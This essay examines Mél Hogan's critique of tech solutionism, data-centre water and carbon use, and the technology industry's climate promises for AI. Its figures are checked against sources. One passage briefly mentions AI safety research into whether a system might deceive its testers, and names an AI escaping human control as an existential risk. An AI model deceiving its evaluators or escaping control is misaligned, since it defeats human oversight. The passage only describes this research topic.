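# Mél Hogan's critique of tech solutionism and climate hope in the technology industry

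## The technology industry's climate promise and Mél Hogan's work

Mél Hogan is a Canadian media scholar who studies data centres, the buildings full of computers that run the internet. Hogan argues that these buildings seriously harm water, land and climate, and that technology companies hide this harm behind promises about the future. In recent years Hogan has extended this argument to artificial intelligence (AI), which companies now promote partly as a way to fight climate change.

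AI was a constant topic at COP28, the United Nations climate conference in Dubai in late 2023, as Combs reported in *AI looms large at Cop28 in Dubai* (2023). In a video interview there for the consulting firm BCG, Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, said the world was not on track for the 43% cut in emissions it needed by 2030, but that AI could "accelerate the existing solutions we have" and bring "up to 10% emissions reductions by 2030". Brandt said AI can forecast wind power 36 hours ahead, which makes the power more valuable, help aircraft avoid leaving contrails (the thin clouds behind planes, which trap heat), and time traffic lights so that cars idle less. AI "isn't the solution unto itself", Brandt added, but seeing practical uses like these was "what's giving people some hope". In an opinion piece for *Fortune* that month, Brandt and Lesser (2023) told policymakers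 that enabling AI "may prove one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today".

The 10% comes from a report that Google and BCG released shortly before the conference. *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023), which announced the report, said that AI "has the potential to help mitigate" 5–10% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. The lower bound was left out in Dubai. Google also omits it from a page for business customers, where it calls AI one of the "best hopes" on climate but concedes that there is no simple fix. The savings already achieved were far smaller. Google estimated that fuel-efficient routes suggested by Google Maps had prevented 2.4 million tonnes of emissions in about two years. The world emits more than 50 billion tonnes a year, so that is less than a thousandth of what even the 5% would require. Google Maps is only one use of AI,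 but its saving was the only one that Matias and Brandt gave in tonnes.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went further in October 2024. He expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway, "because we're not organised to do it", and said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", as quoted in REDD-Monitor's *AI climate hopium is going to burn the planet*.

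In April 2025, the interview series Cleaning Up questioned Brandt about climate targets that Google was struggling to meet. In another interview, with Trellis, Brandt defended the company's pledge to halve its footprint by 2030, although its emissions had already risen 51% above their 2019 level. Brandt said that with challenges of this size, "the point isn't necessarily a check-the-box or a 100 percent achievement".

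### Three claims inside one promise

Statements like these conflate three claims that need quite different evidence: that computing is already clean, that AI will cut more emissions than it causes, and that AI will discover the solution to climate change.

The case for clean computing rests mostly on efficiency. Matias and Brandt report that Google's data centres had an average power usage effectiveness of 1.10, against an industry average of 1.55. The measure divides all the electricity a facility uses by the part that reaches the computers. For every 100 units of electricity that reach the computers, Google uses about 10 on cooling and other overheads, and the average operator uses 55. This is a real achievement, but the ratio can improve every year while total consumption climbs. It also doesn't show where the electricity comes from. The large cloud companies match their use with purchases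 of renewable power, often generated elsewhere, and Imperial College London's *Cloud computing could be producing hidden greenhouse gas emissions* points out that this does not guarantee renewable power in the data centre itself. Hogan responds to the claim that computing is clean in two works, a 2015 study of water at the Utah Data Center and the 2020 essay *The Pandemic's Dark Cloud*.

Matias and Brandt do not compare the 5–10% with an estimate of AI's own future emissions, so they cannot show whether AI will cut more than it emits. They call the growth of its energy use hard to predict. A full account would also have to allow for the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more, cancelling some or all of the saving. The International Energy Agency is fairly hopeful. It expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, slightly more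 than Japan uses today, but thinks AI could eventually save more emissions than data centres add, as even REDD-Monitor, a hostile reader, acknowledges.

AI's climate benefits and its environmental harm may come from different technologies. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi collected prominent industry claims about AI's climate benefits and checked the evidence for them. Most concerned older kinds of AI, which use much less energy than the generative systems (those that produce text and images) now driving the construction of data centres. Brandt's wind forecasts and traffic lights seem to use the older kind. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing at all. Uncited claims can still be true, but Joshi's count is a good reason not to take the industry's totals on trust. In *Extractive AI* (2024), Hogan and Lepage-Richer discuss the promise that AI will prove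 worth its environmental harm, and deny that carbon accounts could settle whether it will.

Schmidt's bet is an example of the third claim, but Google's position at COP28 is not, because Brandt said that AI is no solution in itself. Today's emissions data cannot refute the bet, because its promised benefits lie in the future. The journalist Karen Hao, in an interview with Drilled, called it "a huge gamble" that companies use to excuse present damage. Schmidt and REDD-Monitor disagree less than they seem to. Schmidt thinks that the world is too badly organised to meet its climate goals, and REDD-Monitor largely agrees, arguing that the technology exists and the obstacle is political. Schmidt concludes that we should build more AI, while REDD-Monitor concludes that we should keep fossil fuels in the ground. Even a real discovery in battery chemistry by an AI system would not settle this disagreement,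 because somebody would still have to pay for the batteries and close the coal plants.

Hogan has written less directly about this claim. The closest texts are the last part of "Extractive AI", a co-written paper on escape into space, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024). *Getting democracy wrong* criticises the Asilomar model, where invited experts meet to set principles for their own technology.

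### Solutionism, extractivism and the cloud

Tech solutionism is critics' term for the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that a product can fix. The writer Evgeny Morozov gave the idea its best-known statement in the 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, borrowing the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning. He argues that solutionists recast complicated social situations as neatly defined problems with computable answers, or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise. His criticism can apply even when the answers work, because solutionists reach for them before they have finished asking what the problem is, and a remedy can work as intended and still cause more harm than the original problem. Better-timed traffic lights, for example, reduce idling but don't address why so many people in a city need to drive.

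Hogan calls such measures "technofixes". They lessen a harm but leave its economic and political causes in place. Her examples include moving data centres to cooler climates and planting trees to offset their carbon. Other critics of AI make similar arguments. Benedetta Brevini, a political economist of communication, says in The Syllabus interview *Benedetta Brevini on the AI sublime bubble* that industry and governments treat AI as a "magic wand", and that this fix protects the existing economy from any serious alternative. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argues that leaders who rely on future technology delay climate measures that already work.

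Hogan sees extractivism behind the technofix, meaning an economic order built on taking minerals, energy, water, labour or data from places that are harmed in the process. People often apply the word to AI because developers collect writing and art from the internet without asking. Hogan and Lepage-Richer also use it literally, tracing AI back to cobalt and lithium mines, the water that cools its servers, and contracts between cloud companies and oil producers.

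The cloud is storage and computing that customers rent over the internet. The word suggests something weightless, and Zander, writing on an anthropology blog, objects that it hides the servers, undersea cables and copper lines involved, as well as the effects of their expansion on people and the environment. Much of this computing now happens in hyperscale data centres, very large facilities that firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run or lease. Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that these buildings offer computing at a lower price but "at a greater energy cost". Tarnoff, in *Covid-19 and the Cloud*, by contrast, describes them as digital assembly lines that grew out of the effort to save electricity. Both descriptions can be right, because a hyperscale centre uses less energy per task than the company server rooms it replaces but far more in total, since cheaper computing gets used for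 many more tasks.

Hogan also takes a position in a dispute between two research communities. AI ethics researchers focus on the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, labour abuse and concentrated power. Hogan, whose work is close to theirs, asks them to count the use of water, minerals and electricity among these harms. AI safety researchers focus on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. They study, for instance, whether a system might deceive its testers.

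The dispute also involves existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Possible examples are an engineered pandemic and an AI system that escapes human control. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small reduction in existential risk could matter more than a large benefit today.

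Hogan and Lepage-Richer regard talk of AI's existential threat as a distraction from its current environmental impact. The sociologist Mona Sloane (2026) welcomes a shift in public attention towards AI's current effects, as Americans who once worried about robot overlords now worry about utility bills and noise from data centres.

### From Facebook's servers to AI

Hogan began to study data centres in 2012, after a doctorate in communication at Concordia University in Montréal, and published an article on Facebook's storage facilities the following year. The reading list *Critical Data Center Studies* includes Hogan's later work: the Utah study in 2015, "Big Data Ecologies" in 2018, an article with Kate Jacobson on retrofitted data centres in 2019, and the chapter "The Data Center Industrial Complex" in 2021. AI appears in the titles from 2024, with "The Fumes of AI", "AI is a Hot Mess" and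 "Extractive AI". Hogan had studied the infrastructure for a decade before generative AI began to use it, which helps explain why Hogan treats AI as an expansion of something familiar and gives much less attention to what the models can do.

Hogan started the Environmental Media Lab at the University of Calgary in 2019, and the Faculty of Arts supported it for five years, according to the lab's archived page. Hogan is now an associate professor of film and media at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and agrees to supervise only students who don't use generative AI to write their theses. Hogan's podcast, *The Data Fix*, launched in January 2023 and had 95 episodes by the end of November 2026. Hogan bills it as "a lefty pod about perpetual tech promises".

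Hogan also leads a publicly funded study of DNA data storage, running from 2021 to 2026, which extends research into alternatives to storage that uses so much water and energy. The project fits a little oddly with the rest of Hogan's work, but it suggests that Hogan doesn't dismiss every technical improvement. Hogan objects to improvements that companies offer in place of political change.

### What kind of evidence the work offers

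Hogan mostly interprets documents, buildings and public claims. This approach suits promises, because a promise has effects whether or not it comes true. In the introduction to *Predictions*, a 2026 essay collection, Hogan, Laser and Ongweso call prediction "performative", meaning that a forecast helps bring about the future it describes. If enough investors and ministers believe that AI will fix the climate, they will approve power lines and data centres now. A critic can study that effect without knowing whether the forecast is right, and can also show what the forecast leaves out. Close reading can show, for example, that Brandt's list at COP28 contained wind forecasts and contrails but no proposal to fly less.

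Hogan's approach cannot establish how much carbon AI emits or saves. That requires measuring electricity use, finding out which power plants supplied it, and estimating what would have happened without AI. Hogan does not claim to do this kind of work, and discourages prospective students at Queen's from pursuing projects that need expertise in quantitative social science.

The numbers in Hogan's essays come from other people, often journalists, and some are shaky. "The Pandemic's Dark Cloud", which Hogan presents as "a provocation", compares the energy of a Google search to that of boiling a kettle, citing a newspaper blog post from 2009, eleven years before the essay. In "Extractive AI", Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that hyperscale data centres use between 1% and 4% of global *energy* supplies. Matias and Brandt put all data centres at 1–1.3% of global *electricity* demand in 2022. Electricity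 makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the 1–4% range is plausible for electricity but much too high for energy. Such errors do little damage to an argument about who owns the infrastructure and who bears its burdens, but they matter a lot if a reader takes the same essay as evidence on net emissions.

Anne Pasek identified a limit to starting from buildings in *The Nature of Data Centers* (2019). Media scholars like to begin with a particular data centre because its size disproves the idea of a weightless cloud. But data and carbon credits are interchangeable, and companies trade both across great distances. A firm can set the power it uses in Virginia against a wind farm in another state, and studying the Virginia building won't show whether the trade was honest.

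## The cloud sold as clean: data centres, water and carbon offsets

### Water at the Utah Data Center

In 2013, as Edward Snowden's leaks were exposing the scale of its surveillance, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was finishing a data centre in Bluffdale, Utah. The agency needed water to cool its servers, and Utah is one of the driest US states. Planning documents put the need at 1.7 million US gallons (6.4 million litres) a day, later revised to 1.2 million, according to Daily Kos. Bluffdale built a $3 million water system to secure the project, City Weekly reported in *Water Water* (2016). The NSA paid $2.05 per thousand gallons, while other high-volume businesses paid $3.35, Techdirt reported in *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014).

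The agency tried to keep its actual water use secret. When *Salt Lake Tribune* reporter Nate Carlisle asked for local records on the site, he got them with the water figures blacked out, according to EEJournal's *Why does the NSA want to keep its water usage a secret?* In a letter quoted by Daily Kos, the NSA argued that anyone who knew the rate of water use "could ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities" of the centre. But Utah's State Records Committee ordered Bluffdale to release the figures in 2014.

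Opponents of surveillance could also challenge the NSA over its water supply. Utah residents have no say in what the agency intercepts, but they can ask who gets the city's water and at what price. Kloc reported in *Will Utah cut off the NSA data center's water?* that campaigners had suggested turning off the supply. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for limits on federal power, promoted laws to deny public utilities to the agency's domestic surveillance programmes.

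In *Data Flows and Water Woes*, Hogan (2015) used this dispute to argue that surveillance is inseparable from the physical systems that support it. The study draws on new materialism, which treats physical things as active forces in events. Hogan told the digital labour researcher Sarah T. Roberts (2015) in an interview about the study that repeating that "matter matters" is not enough without a concrete case. Hogan saw a parallel in Utah between a failure to treat nature as finite and a compulsion to track all human activity. The NSA's letter lends some support to the study's main argument, because the agency itself treated a water bill as information about spying.

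Hogan's case depends less on the volume of water than on the discount, the secrecy and the question of who decides, because reported use has been well below the figure she gives. Her abstract puts the site's need at a million gallons or more a day. The highest monthly figure for 2014 was 6.6 million gallons, in August, according to a wire story reposted as *Big Brother update* (2015). That is about 213,000 gallons a day, roughly a fifth of the million that the US Army Corps of Engineers had predicted. Use later grew to more than 128 million gallons in the year to May 2022, or about 350,000 a day, which the Standard-Examiner, in *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* (2022), compared to the needs of nearly 2,100 residents.

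These later figures also show that the campaign to cut off the water failed. Events have given more support to Hogan's expectation that water might help the public see data as "deeply material". Utahns are now arguing over the Stratos Project, a proposed AI data-centre complex, and Hart's *Data and Drought* describes an unlikely coalition of residents who oppose it over water, energy and surveillance.

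### From lockdown to land return

Hogan extended the argument from one site to the whole internet in "The Pandemic's Dark Cloud", written in November 2020 for A Nourishing Network. The essay begins with the apparent benefits of lockdown. Satellite images showed less pollution over China and the US, "Nature is healing" became a meme, and work, school and shopping moved online. Hogan asks whether the internet could "inadvertently save the environment".

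Hogan writes that the internet and its devices cause 2–4% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and that these emissions will double by 2025. Data centres get more than 80% of their energy from fossil-fuel power stations. Online video made up 60% of data traffic even before the pandemic. A Google search uses as much energy as boiling a kettle, and a year of work email emits as much carbon as driving 320 kilometres. Hogan concludes that this way of living was already unsustainable.

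Some browser add-ons let people measure the footprint of their own internet use. Hogan thinks they do not address the larger question, "Why is the internet like this?" Hogan's answer is capitalism and extractivism, which have produced systems that reinforce one another and enrich very few people. Because these systems are hard to abolish, Hogan argues, people settle for technofixes such as more efficient software, cooler sites for data centres and carbon offsets.

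A carbon offset is a payment to someone else to cut or absorb emissions, which the buyer then subtracts from its own total. In Fortune's *AI has destroyed Google's promise of carbon neutrality* (2024), Truitt compared relying on offsets alone to exercising without changing one's diet. On that view, a company should cut its own emissions first and offset only the remainder. Hogan rejects both offsets and efficient software, because the solutions come from the same "greed-driven, competitive, and market-driven agendas" as the problems.

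Hogan then turns to hardware. People discard 50 million tons of electronics a year, and the amount grows by 5% annually. Rare-earth mining has turned fields of wheat and corn into lakes of toxic sludge, and miners, assembly workers and content moderators all work in harsh conditions. Hogan's source for the toxic lakes is a *Daily Mail* article about the harm Britain's wind power does in China, so not all of that damage is due to the internet. But the article also suggests that a cloud run on wind would still depend on mines.

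Hogan offers an alternative in the essay's last paragraph. Humanity can go extinct from the effects of its "neoliberal colonial institutions", Hogan argues, or settlers can admit their failures as colonisers and act differently. Hogan proposes returning public lands to Indigenous peoples, defunding the police and dismantling white supremacy, and writes, "We transform ourselves, and our communication systems will follow." An earlier footnote links to the manifesto of Land Back, a movement to restore Indigenous control of land.

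Hogan does not explain how any of this would change the internet. One possible link is control of land, which mines, cables and data centres all need. An Indigenous nation that held the land could refuse them or set terms, though it might also welcome them for the income. Hogan also does not say which data centres would close, who would run the rest, or what should happen to emissions in the meantime.

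The case against technofixes is also incomplete, because a measure can be worth taking even if it leaves the cause of a problem in place. If putting a data centre in a cooler place saves electricity, it does so whatever the owner's motives, and someone who wants to end the market economy could support it while working toward that goal. Hogan's objection is strongest against companies that present such measures as sufficient.

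### The search and the kettle

The comparison between a search and a kettle is the easiest of Hogan's numbers to check. Heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 °C takes about 93 watt-hours (Wh):

1 kg × 4,186 joules per kg per °C × 80 °C ≈ 335,000 joules ≈ 93 Wh

In *Powering a Google search* (January 2009), Google put the energy used by an average search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 Wh, including work done in advance such as building the search index. Boiling that litre takes 93 Wh, as much energy as about 310 searches. Heating only a 250 ml cup would take as much as nearly 80.

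Hogan's version also exaggerates the claim that started the controversy. The original newspaper story, based on work by the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross, equated two searches with boiling a kettle for a cup of tea. Within days, Prospect questioned even that comparison in *How many cuppas in a google?* (2009). Google called the estimate many times too high, and the *Sunday Times* then accepted Google's figure of 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide per search instead of 7 grams.

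Google had an interest in a low number, but there was also a real dispute about what to count. Willison (2009), in *Leo Hickman on the carbon cost of Googling*, explained that Wissner-Gross seemed to include Google's spare capacity, while Google counted only the servers that handled the query. Even if Google's figure were ten times too low, a litre would still equal 31 searches.

Video may account for 60% of internet traffic, but it does not necessarily use 60% of the energy. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that network equipment draws power according to the number and speed of its ports, so sending more data does not raise consumption in proportion.

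These corrections weaken Hogan's answer to the lockdown question. Whether life online was greener depends on what it replaced, and Hogan never compares a video call with the commute it saved. By Google's figures, driving an average car for one kilometre emitted as much as a thousand searches. Judged on carbon alone, a day of working from home could easily have been greener for someone who usually drove to work.

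A kettle comparison does not refute the essay's claims about mines, discarded electronics and working conditions. It measures personal use, which Hogan herself advises people to stop concentrating on.

### Data-centre energy before and after 2018

Technofixes have a better record than the essay suggests. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet and colleagues (2020) challenged the common belief that data centres' energy use was rising as fast as demand for their services. Earlier studies had often extrapolated from past trends, whereas Masanet and colleagues combined data on how much equipment was installed, how it ran and how much energy it used. They found consumption had grown by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 terawatt-hours, or 1% of the world's electricity, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020).

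In 2015 Hogan told Roberts that the planet "cannot" materially support consumption at "today's data-driven expansion rates". For electricity, at least, that claim fits poorly with the evidence, because data centres were then meeting rapidly growing demand with hardly any extra electricity, thanks to the kind of efficiency that the 2020 essay dismisses.

The slow growth in data centres' electricity use did not last. They used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This estimate and the earlier one are only roughly comparable, but together they suggest that growth rose from under 1% a year before 2018 to about 13% a year afterwards. Much of the recent surge comes from AI, which the essay does not mention. Hogan was right that efficiency would not hold down energy use for long, but a reader in 2020 had good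 evidence for thinking it would.

A global total is also a poor guide to what a data centre does to the place around it. Hogan and Gwendolyn Blue wrote about these local effects in their 2024 chapter "Big Cloud Solastalgia". Solastalgia is the philosopher Glenn Albrecht's word for the distress people feel when their home environment changes for the worse while they still live there. Offsets bought elsewhere cannot make up for what they lose. The idea also fits Hogan's remark in the pandemic essay that the internet question is "more emotional, even, than it is political". In an interview for the AI Now Institute, the writer Naomi Klein summed up the attitude of people in dry regions as "Your cloud is not more important than our river."

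### Green branding after the AI boom

Technology companies have long defended their energy use by pointing to savings elsewhere. In Google's *Energy and the Internet* (May 2009), the executive Urs Hölzle cited a Climate Group study to argue that emissions from information technology "pay for themselves", since moving electrons is more efficient than moving atoms. Kate Brandt made a similar case for AI at COP28 in 2023. Governments have helped to spread the idea. On Ireland's peat bogs, Bresnihan and Brodie found industry, government and partly state-owned bodies presenting big technology companies as solutions to climate change.

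Hogan told Roberts in 2015 that the renewable energy efforts of Facebook, Apple and Google were "noteworthy" but drew attention away from total consumption. Google's latest figures support her point. Its emissions rose 18% in 2025, to 81% above their 2019 level, according to ESG Dive. To keep its 2030 pledge, the company would now have to cut them by more than 70% in five years. Axios reported in *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) that the company's water consumption rose 34% to 10.9 billion gallons. That is about 85 times what the NSA site used in the year to May 2022.

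Brandt (2026) gave a more cheerful account in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. Brandt wrote that Google had cut its operational emissions by 2% while its electricity use grew by 37%, and that this proved it could "decouple" growth in its operations from its carbon footprint. Much further down the post, Brandt reported that supply-chain emissions had risen by 25%. The post omits the 18% increase in total emissions.

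Microsoft promised in 2020 to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon than it emits. Its emissions rose 25% in its 2025 financial year to 20.3 million tonnes, about 58% above the 2020 baseline, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*. Part of the rise came from more honest accounting. Microsoft had been buying "unbundled" renewable energy certificates, which let a company claim green power that an existing plant has already sold to someone else as ordinary electricity. S&P Global (2026) noted that critics have long called this greenwashing because the purchase need not add clean power to the grid.

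When Microsoft paused these purchases, its reported emissions from electricity rose about tenfold. That rise accounts for more than half of the year's total increase, although new data centres also contributed to it. In its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), Microsoft still says that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy. The certificates had made the company look cleaner without changing what its servers consumed. This is better evidence for Hogan's suspicion of green branding than anything in the pandemic essay.

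Microsoft's position on water has also moved closer to Hogan's. The company reports replenishing more water worldwide than it withdrew, but concedes that global volumes are "not enough" and that the work must become more local. It has begun to publish its data centres' energy and water use by metropolitan area, information of the kind Carlisle had to fight for in Utah.

Klein told the AI Now Institute that technology companies went through a period of "greenwashing" but could not keep to their climate claims while racing to build ever larger AI systems. Drilled wrote that the industry's climate promises had "evaporated", and that companies now promise instead that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined future AI with the full range of human abilities, will save the planet.

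"Evaporated" is too strong. Microsoft has kept its 2030 target and denies lowering its ambition. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data-centre developers are also planning many gas plants of their own, however, and technology companies have become more cautious about results. Brandt now calls Google's climate goals "intentionally aspirational" and says reaching them is "getting harder".

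This retreat partly vindicates Hogan. When computing grew faster than the supply of clean power, the companies kept growing and softened their claims, as one would expect if the claims had always come second to the business. But it also makes exposure less effective. Hogan told Roberts that understanding the infrastructure "allows for powerful action and intervention", yet Google now publishes its rising emissions itself and continues to build, much as Bluffdale continued to supply the NSA after the records came out.

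Google already admits that the cloud is dirty, so critics who show only this aren't telling it anything new. It now defends its record more by pointing to what its technology does for others. Brandt estimates that nine products, including Nest thermostats and fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, helped users avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times Google's own emissions.

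## Why Hogan says efficient AI is not enough

Google defends itself by saying that its products save more emissions elsewhere than the company causes. Hogan and the media scholar Théo Lepage-Richer had already rejected this kind of promise in "Extractive AI" (2024), an essay published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University. The centre's website dates the essay to October 2021, but the text cites news stories from 2024.

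Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that AI models differ greatly in design and purpose but "all intensify extractivism", wherever people use them. Their case against relying on efficiency runs roughly as follows:

1. Training and running AI takes more computing power than most companies own, so they rent it from hyperscale data centres.
2. Only a few technology companies and investors can afford to build these centres, which gives them growing control over energy, water and minerals.
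3. The same companies work closely with oil, gas and mining firms, so investment in AI also becomes investment in extraction.
4. Emissions reports, smaller datasets and other efficiency measures leave these relationships as they are.
5. Efficient AI is therefore not enough, and reducing the damage significantly also requires changing the economic conditions that produced it.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that cloud companies can now press governments and power companies into reviving "defunct coal plants". But the headline of the Bloomberg article they cite is about old plants "sticking around", which is bad for the climate but different from reopening closed ones. Their other example is Microsoft's 2023 agreement to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company. The agreement shows influence over energy investment, but if Helion succeeds,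 it will supply low-carbon power.

They point out that cobalt, nickel, lithium and rare earths often come from conflict zones with weak labour laws, and that mining them contaminates groundwater. They don't estimate AI's share of the demand for these minerals. Most lithium goes into batteries, especially for electric cars, so much of this damage would continue without AI.

For the third step, they cite Google Cloud's arrival in Saudi Arabia through a partnership with the state oil company Aramco, and a first-hand account of cloud computing in Kazakhstan's oil industry. There, the technology also let managers watch their workers more closely, and the account's author looks to workers' rights as the main source of resistance. These cases show that the two industries do business together, but not how much additional oil is extracted as a result.

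### "Not an accounting problem"

Hogan and Lepage-Richer list four measures that researchers have proposed: making companies report their models' carbon emissions, using smaller datasets where possible, renting computing from nearby data centres, and training models when demand for electricity is low. They associate these with "frugal AI", which is meant to produce reliable results from less data and computing power. They take their definition from a blog post by Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, about getting "value at scale without breaking the bank". Frugality in that sense helps a customer afford more AI, which was not what the researchers had in mind.

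Hogan and Lepage-Richer write that "AI's extractivism is not an accounting problem". The first of their two reasons is that carbon accounts omit much of the damage, such as water taken from dry regions or toxins from mineral processing plants. But this is an argument for fuller accounts. If most reporting rules ignore the processing plants, regulators can change the rules.

Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that even a complete account would leave the same people owning the data centres and deciding what to use them for. A company could halve a model's electricity use, report the figure honestly and still take water from a town that objects. But a town needs accounts to fight back, as in the dispute over the NSA's hidden water figures.

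Hogan and Lepage-Richer explain the underlying cause by citing Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist who held that environmental problems grow out of social ones. Bookchin warned that people who overlook the market's pressure to "grow or die" will "falsely tend to blame technology as such". On this view, AI speeds up an economic system it did not create. They also quote the writer James Bridle, who argues that AI's greatest need under capitalism is "the fuel for its own expansion".

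Bookchin's argument explains why Hogan and Lepage-Richer expect efficiency to fail. A firm that must grow to survive will use its savings on electricity to buy more computing. But the argument also makes their opening claim harder to defend, because if technology as such is not to blame, AI built under other conditions need not be extractive. Bookchin himself argued in the 1965 essay *Towards a Liberatory Technology* that automation could free people from toil. Hogan and Lepage-Richer allow somewhat for this possibility when they write about AI "in its current form", but they don't describe any other form.

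### Strubell, Luccioni and the rebound effect

Hogan and Lepage-Richer say that efficiency measures ignore the wider social and political stakes. This criticism is unfair to some of the researchers they name. In 2019, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum drew attention to the energy used to train language models. They also recommended shared, publicly funded computing for academics, because the expense was shutting out anyone without access to industry's machines. "Extractive AI" raised much the same worry about concentrated power five years later. Aimee van Wynsberghe, whom the essay places among "engineers and quantitative researchers", is a philosopher whose definition of sustainable AI includes social justice.

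In 2022 Sasha Luccioni and two colleagues estimated the carbon footprint of BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained on a public supercomputer in France. Training used 433 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, about a third of the 1,287 MWh estimated for OpenAI's similarly sized GPT-3. It emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a twentieth of GPT-3's total, largely because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Including the manufacture of the equipment and the power it drew while idle doubled BLOOM's figure to about 50 tonnes. Careful measurements like these show that the choice of power grid can matter more than the choice of software when training a model.

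Luccioni and Strubell have since moved closer to Hogan's position. The reading list *Critical Data Center Studies* includes *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, their 2025 paper with Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*. The paper concerns Jevons' paradox, named after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that better technology alone cannot ensure AI does less harm, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits. They want researchers to combine measurements of a system's whole life cycle with economic and social analysis, and they want to challenge the "market-driven imperatives" behind AI's growth.

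Some simple arithmetic clarifies what is left of the dispute:

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

If efficiency halves the energy per task, total energy use still rises if people run more than twice as many tasks. Google reported that the energy for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, yet its total electricity use grew by 37% in 2025. These figures are consistent with a rebound but don't prove one, because prompts are only part of Google's computing and demand might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains.

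Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford treat the rebound as something researchers can study and governments can counter, whereas Hogan and Lepage-Richer see growth as built into the market. Hogan and Lepage-Richer do not consider a legal cap on a data centre's total electricity or water use, which would test their view because it would block the rebound at that site without abolishing the market.

### What it takes to train one model

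Hogan and Lepage-Richer report that training GPT-3 took roughly 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling, and complain that very few journalists noted how much higher the figure would have been in a warmer place. Pengfei Li and colleagues, who produced the figure, had made this comparison in the first version of *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023). They estimated that the same training in Microsoft's Asian data centres would have used three times as much water.

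Even the higher figure is small compared with the water use of a large data centre. At its 2022 rate, the NSA's Utah site used about as much water in 13 hours as it took to cool GPT-3 during its entire training run.

A figure from Hogan's 2024 chapter "AI is a Hot Mess" has the same problem. According to *AI Is a Hot Mess II*, a course page that summarises the chapter, Hogan argues that AI is technologically and ideologically unsustainable, and that training GPT-3 used as much electricity as 120 US homes do in a year. The comparison is about right, but at their 2025 rate, the world's data centres use that much in under a minute and a half. A training run from 2020 is a poor guide to AI's footprint now, because newer models need far more computing to train and every use of a model adds to the total.

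Large totals can also change as people repeat them. In *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, a March 2026 conversation between Crawford and the architect Marina Otero in Harvard Design Magazine, one speaker says the International Energy Agency expects AI to use as much energy as Japan within two years. The agency's 2025 projection was for the electricity used by all data centres in 2030, whether or not they run AI. The speaker also describes an industry campaign to dispute AI's water use. Critics could answer it better with local figures than with large totals, since even a modest amount of water can matter in a drought.

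### Will AI repay its footprint?

In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the IEA estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Their use grew slightly faster in 2025 than the rate needed to reach the agency's projection for 2030.

The IEA expected data centres' emissions to rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to 300 million in 2035, or 500 million if AI grows much faster. It compared this with a scenario in which factories, buildings and transport widely adopt existing AI tools, saving 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. On these numbers, about a fifth of the possible savings would offset data centres' emissions, or a little over a third in the faster-growth case. But the IEA warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption, and that without it the savings could be marginal.

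The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more optimistic in the 2025 paper *Green and Intelligent*. They modelled how far AI could speed up the spread of cleaner technologies in electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They estimated that this could save 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035, while data centres would add 0.4–1.6 billion. Even with the smallest saving and the largest addition, the net saving would be 1.6 billion tonnes a year.

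Stern and colleagues' range is more than twice the IEA's figure, partly because it includes food, where the savings depend on AI improving meat substitutes and on people choosing to eat them. They also argue that governments must steer AI towards these uses. Both studies estimate what AI could save under favourable conditions, which is a much weaker claim than Schmidt's bet that AI will solve the problem.

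The industry's own claims are less well supported. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, announced Joshi's audit in February 2026 with the headline that 74% of the industry's claims about AI's climate benefits are "unproven". In the audit, 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and the 74% appears to be all the rest. "Unproven" is therefore accurate only if it means that the company cited no such research.

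AI also adds emissions by helping companies extract oil and gas, and the IEA's and Stern's totals leave these out. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced that cloud and AI tools could raise ExxonMobil's output in the Permian Basin, the largest US oilfield, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would emit nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about two-fifths of Microsoft's reported emissions in its 2025 financial year.

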